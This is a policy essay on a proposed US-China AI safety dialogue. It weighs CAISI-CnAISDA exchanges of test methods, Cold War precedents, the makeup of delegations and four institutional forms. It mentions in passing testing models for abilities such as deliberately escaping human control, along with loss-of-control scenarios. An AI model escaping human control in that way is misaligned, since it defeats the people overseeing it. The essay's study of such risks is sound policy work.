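For now, American specialists would probably have more to teach than their Chinese counterparts about testing AI for dangerous new abilities. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that technical research on frontier AI safety has a long history in America but is newer in China. He thinks the most valuable result of the talks could be shared approaches to testing for abilities such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately escaping human control.

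In return, Sheehan suggests, Americans could learn from China's four years of experience in regulating AI. China requires developers to register and test models, and it keeps revising the technical standards they must meet. But CAISI would have trouble using this experience because it can't require companies to do anything, so Congress might learn more from it. Much of the Chinese system also grew out of controls on political content, which Sheehan doesn't want America to copy.

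Sheehan also argues that the next breakthrough in safety could come from China, where researchers have done inventive work with much less computing power. That is possible, but it is a weak reason to give something away today. A better reason for America to accept an unequal exchange is that Americans become safer if an American method makes a Chinese open-weight model harder to misuse, even if China shares nothing in return.

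### Can testers share knowledge without helping the rival more?

Sheehan offers a rule of thumb. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, America would probably want even its adversaries to use it. The reasoning can take the form of a simple inequality. Let H be the harm that America expects from accidents and misuse involving Chinese models, and let V be the cost to America if those models became twice as capable. If the effects are proportional, sharing the technique pays when

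0.25 × H > 0.02 × V

or when H is more than 8% of V. But this assumes that Chinese developers use the technique to make their models safer. Suppose that all of them learn from it how to make their models more capable, but only a fifth of the safety benefit materialises. The left side then falls to 0.05 × H, and H has to exceed 40% of V.

Nobody can measure H or V, and a small gain in ability might matter a lot if it let a model do something dangerous for the first time. The inequality is still useful because it shows how much depends on whether developers adopt the safety measure. A filter for dangerous biology questions adds almost nothing to a model's abilities, so it passes easily. A better way of drawing out a model's hacking skills could fail even if the testers sharing it mean well. Where a direct technical exchange seems too risky, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss broader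 approaches to testing instead.

Both supporters and opponents of a technical channel cite the Cold War. McGuire points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other's nuclear weapons programmes, and he thinks America and China shouldn't help each other develop advanced AI. MacCarthy, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, replies that the two Cold War rivals worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data. Both are right about the history, since the superpowers helped each other count and monitor weapons but not build them. These two kinds of help are harder to separate for AI, because a good test of a dangerous ability can also help a developer improve it.

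#### What would Washington learn about China?

Some former American officials support the talks for what they could learn about Chinese AI. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, described the talks as a way to see where China is going with AI and its "successes and failures". She warned that without them America would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", according to Chow.

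Chu's argument might persuade an American who sees talks as a favour to Beijing, but it could also damage the channel, because Chinese officials can read her remarks too. A Shanghai tester who thinks CAISI wants to find weaknesses to exploit will bring only published material, and China's counter-espionage law gives that tester another reason to be careful. Washington will struggle to use the same talks both to collect intelligence on Chinese vulnerabilities and to encourage Chinese testers to discuss their failures.

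The claim is more convincing for smaller disclosures. In a conversation about loss of control, CAISI's staff would soon notice which tests the Chinese side had run and which it had only read about. Chinese testers would learn the same about CAISI, but what the two sides learned would not put a power grid at risk.

### False comfort

A channel could also lead each government to overestimate the other's precautions. Sheehan responds to this objection by distinguishing trust from confidence. Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say that they take a risk "very seriously". But he thinks a sustained conversation often shows whether the other side has worked seriously on a problem. Americans could then have confidence in the other side's understanding without trusting its intentions.

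He also sees a danger in silence. Leaders who know nothing about the other country's tests and safeguards will assume it is racing ahead recklessly, and may then cut corners themselves.

The weakness in Sheehan's answer is that China would send the people who understand the risks best. The American side would learn little about Moonshot or DeepSeek from a careful account by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CAISI can check such accounts well as long as Chinese companies publish their models. If Chinese experts describe strong safeguards but the next open-weight model answers most malicious requests, CAISI will find out within days. Chinese testers can't check American claims as thoroughly, because they don't get the versions of American models that CAISI tests.

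### Would the channel become a bargaining chip?

Critics cited in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use safety talks as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. A contributor there concedes they may be right, but replies that AI has advanced rapidly since the Geneva talks and that China now pays more attention to its risks.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening chip controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory. He argues that the controls didn't stop China from building powerful AI, so America shouldn't treat them as non-negotiable.

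McGuire, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander disagree about much else, but all of them want to keep chips out of the safety talks. Sheehan gives the most practical reason, which is that making AI safe takes sustained effort, and a government that treats it as a concession to another country will do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away. MacCarthy and Schonander apply the same principle to the US government, arguing that it should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

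They have the better argument, because Washington could count the chips it delivered but would struggle to tell how much safety it had received. Keeping the subjects apart will still be difficult while the same two officials, Bessent and He Lifeng, negotiate both. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi will probably decide the fate of the tariff truce when they meet in Miami in mid-December, so the future of the AI dialogue could depend on a tariff dispute.

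### Would it work when needed?

McGuire doubts that countries build serious crisis arrangements before they have had a serious crisis. He writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months later the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have never had a comparable scare.

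The September 2026 agreement is partial evidence against McGuire, because Washington and Beijing promised an AI incident channel without first coming close to a catastrophe. But they have not announced who will answer it, so he may still be right about what it takes to make such a channel work.

Godek and Elmgren favour the two militaries' talks on safety at sea as a precedent. Those talks suggest that the countries can keep up narrow, regular meetings, but they don't show that anyone will answer the phone in an emergency.

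Specialists are more confident that cooperation would be valuable than that it would happen. In a survey described in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, experts on US-China relations gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. People involved in Track 2 talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic, perhaps because they know their Chinese counterparts better or because pessimists don't join such talks. Misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons scored well on value and feasibility combined.

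Fixing flaws in open-source software would be a sensible early project. Chinese law lets a tester report a flaw to a product's maker, and the makers of open-source software are the volunteers and companies that maintain it. American and Chinese testers should therefore be able to send their findings to the same maintainers without revealing unpatched flaws to each other.

An emergency channel could do harm if governments came to rely on it and it then failed. Comparing test methods carries less of this risk, because the comparison is useful even if nobody ever sends a warning.

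### What should the talks be for?

MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to exchange practices without negotiating. The exchange wouldn't aim at a treaty or even shared norms. Their model is Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. In their account, the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each had already decided on it for its own reasons.

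They present McGuire as someone who would turn the dialogue into a negotiation over limits on AI, but his article is more cautious. McGuire writes that Trump's aim in Beijing should be to create the conditions for a later agreement. For now he would accept a dialogue confined to safety, which could build relationships, while the United States closed every gap in its chip controls. He thinks closing those gaps could extend America's lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China might then accept limits on its own AI in exchange for modest limits on America's, and would be more likely to keep its word for fear of being caught.

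Anthropic, which supports efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety, similarly argued in May that a larger lead would strengthen them (Anthropic, 2026). According to Domino Theory, Anthropic reasons that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly.

McGuire's own evidence shows a problem with his plan. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. If America widened its lead and then proposed limits, those strategists would have more reason to believe this. McGuire would answer that fear of American AI would outweigh their suspicion. Nobody has tested either prediction, and testing McGuire's would mean waiting years for an agreement.

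Paul Triolo wants the talks to do more, and sooner. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal for a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft, and use by third parties. The notes to the Sinica Podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a reason the dialogue feels like a last, best chance. They also describe a cycle in which each country treats AI more and more as a security matter, which leaves people who work on safety with fewer resources.

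In July MacCarthy and Schonander thought Triolo's mechanism was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Ten weeks later the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, so Triolo was more realistic about crisis management than they were. The September agreement contained no red lines, but Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that both presidents had agreed not to let AI take major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne. That comes close to Triolo's red line on military escalation.

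Much of this dispute is about what should come first. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines after a period of confidence-building, and McGuire would consider limits after a period of pressure. All three plans would need testers, because a red line on biological weapons means little until both sides can tell whether a model has crossed it. Exchanging test methods is the part of that work they could start now.

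### The gap between expertise and authority

The 2024 talks in Geneva are the standard example of a meeting between the wrong people. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into trade and politics. McGuire gives much the same account, though he served in the administration that sent the American team.

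Asia Society is less flattering about the Americans. It says generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council staffed the channel, and neither country sent institutions that had both technical skill and authority over frontier models. China's internet regulator and industry ministry had supporting roles alongside its diplomats. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, adds the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission to the Chinese delegation and, as far as he knows, the Commerce Department to the American one. The Americans probably knew the subject better, but policymakers, not people who test models, led both delegations.

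The underlying problem is the expertise-authority gap that Asia Society sees in both capitals, where the people who can judge a technical proposal can't approve it. If CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory worked out a shared test of whether a model helps novices with biology, the testers would know whether the test revealed anything dangerous, but the officials above them would not. An official who doesn't understand a proposal is safest delaying it. But if ministers meet without testers, they can agree that a risk is serious but not on how to measure it.

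According to Sheehan, throughout the Chinese system the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and those with power often have little experience of foreigners or little wish to deal with them. The Cyberspace Administration, for example, has run mandatory tests of AI models for years and serves as the office of a party commission headed by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. But as far as Sheehan knows, it has rarely discussed technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials.

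If China sent Cai himself, as a rumour suggested it might, and he brought specialists from the regulator that tests models, the delegation would have both expertise and authority, since he heads the commission above that regulator. MacCarthy and Schonander feared that he would make the first meeting political, but their own advice supports such a delegation. They want each country to send senior officials together with technical experts from the main agencies.

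### Four possible forms

| Form | What it needs | Main risk | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct arrangement between CAISI and CnAISDA | Approval in Washington and a Chinese mandate for CnAISDA | CnAISDA can't bind its members | Comparing methods and open-weight models |
| Expert group under the official dialogue | Written instructions from both governments, and named agencies | A trade dispute stops the meetings | Definitions, incident follow-up and anything sensitive |
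| A third country's institute | A host that both sides trust | Slow, and the host may leak or favour one side | Comparing results without revealing them |
| Standards bodies such as ISO | Material meant for publication, and patience | A contest over whose standard wins | Shared vocabulary and published test procedures |

**A direct arrangement** would put specialists in touch with the least formality. But CnAISDA doesn't test models and can't make promises for the institutions that do. Sheehan was told that CnAISDA comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart, used to run that agency, and one of his protégés runs it now. If Sheehan's information is right, He Lifeng may be able to strengthen the arrangement by getting CnAISDA a clearer mandate. Asia Society hopes that the official dialogue will push China to concentrate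 its testing in a few of CnAISDA's members and give them more power.

CAISI would be an awkward partner too. Asia Society notes that the expertise that makes CAISI useful also ties it to sometimes politicised American assessments of Chinese companies. It also says CAISI's officials haven't engaged seriously with China's AI safety community so far, even at international meetings both attended.

**An expert group under the official dialogue** would have the authority CnAISDA lacks. Sheehan suggests that the Cyberspace Administration could lead a working group on testing while another agency, perhaps the state planning agency, led the whole delegation. CAISI would be the natural American member. The group could call on the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT for particular tests.

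Such a group would depend on cooperation between the Treasury and Commerce departments. Bessent's Treasury leads the dialogue with a small staff and little background in AI, while CAISI belongs to Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department. Bessent had spoken publicly of differences between the two departments over chip restrictions, and played them down after the Shenzhen meeting, according to AsiaOne. If the two secretaries fell out again, CAISI's staff would be working on Bessent's project while reporting to Lutnick.

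A third country's institute could be a useful intermediary. Singapore is the obvious candidate, since it has led joint tests with the Americans and worked with the Beijing academy BAAI. In a comparison of 200 tasks, CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory could each send Singapore a list of the tasks that a model had solved. Singapore would tell them only how many tasks they disagreed on, so both sides would learn whether their methods differed without giving each other a list of attacks that work.

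Going through Singapore wouldn't avoid American export controls if CAISI knew that controlled material would end up in China, and it would be too slow for an emergency. The wider network of institutes is a harder route, though China has wanted to join it. Sheehan reports that foreign contacts told China in 2024 that it would need an AI safety institute even to be considered for an invitation to the network's first meeting. This helped bring about CnAISDA, but China is still not a member of the network.

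**Standards bodies** face the fewest legal obstacles. The national standards bodies of the United States and China both belong to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Even BAAI could take part under the American exemption for public standards. The working group led by Zhou Bowen would be a natural source of Chinese experts, and Sheehan expects the group to become central to how China deals with frontier risks.

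But international standards usually take years to write, while Z.ai released two important models within about two months in 2026. CAISI also has orders to secure American dominance of AI standards, so its delegates would be competing with the Chinese experts they were meant to learn from. ISO is a good place to agree on what "loss of control" means, but it is poorly suited to urgent reports of an actual case.

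The expert group is the best of the four because it is the only one that people with authority over testing on both sides would have agreed to join. It doesn't rule out the others. Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to emerge over one to two years, with political oversight above technical links between expert bodies. CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory could do the testing under the group's instructions, and Singapore could take over the comparisons if the official dialogue broke down.

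The group's written mandate would matter more than its name. The mandate could limit the first year's work to published methods and open-weight models, list the institutions that may attend, and set meeting dates in advance so that a dispute over tariffs or chips doesn't automatically cancel them.
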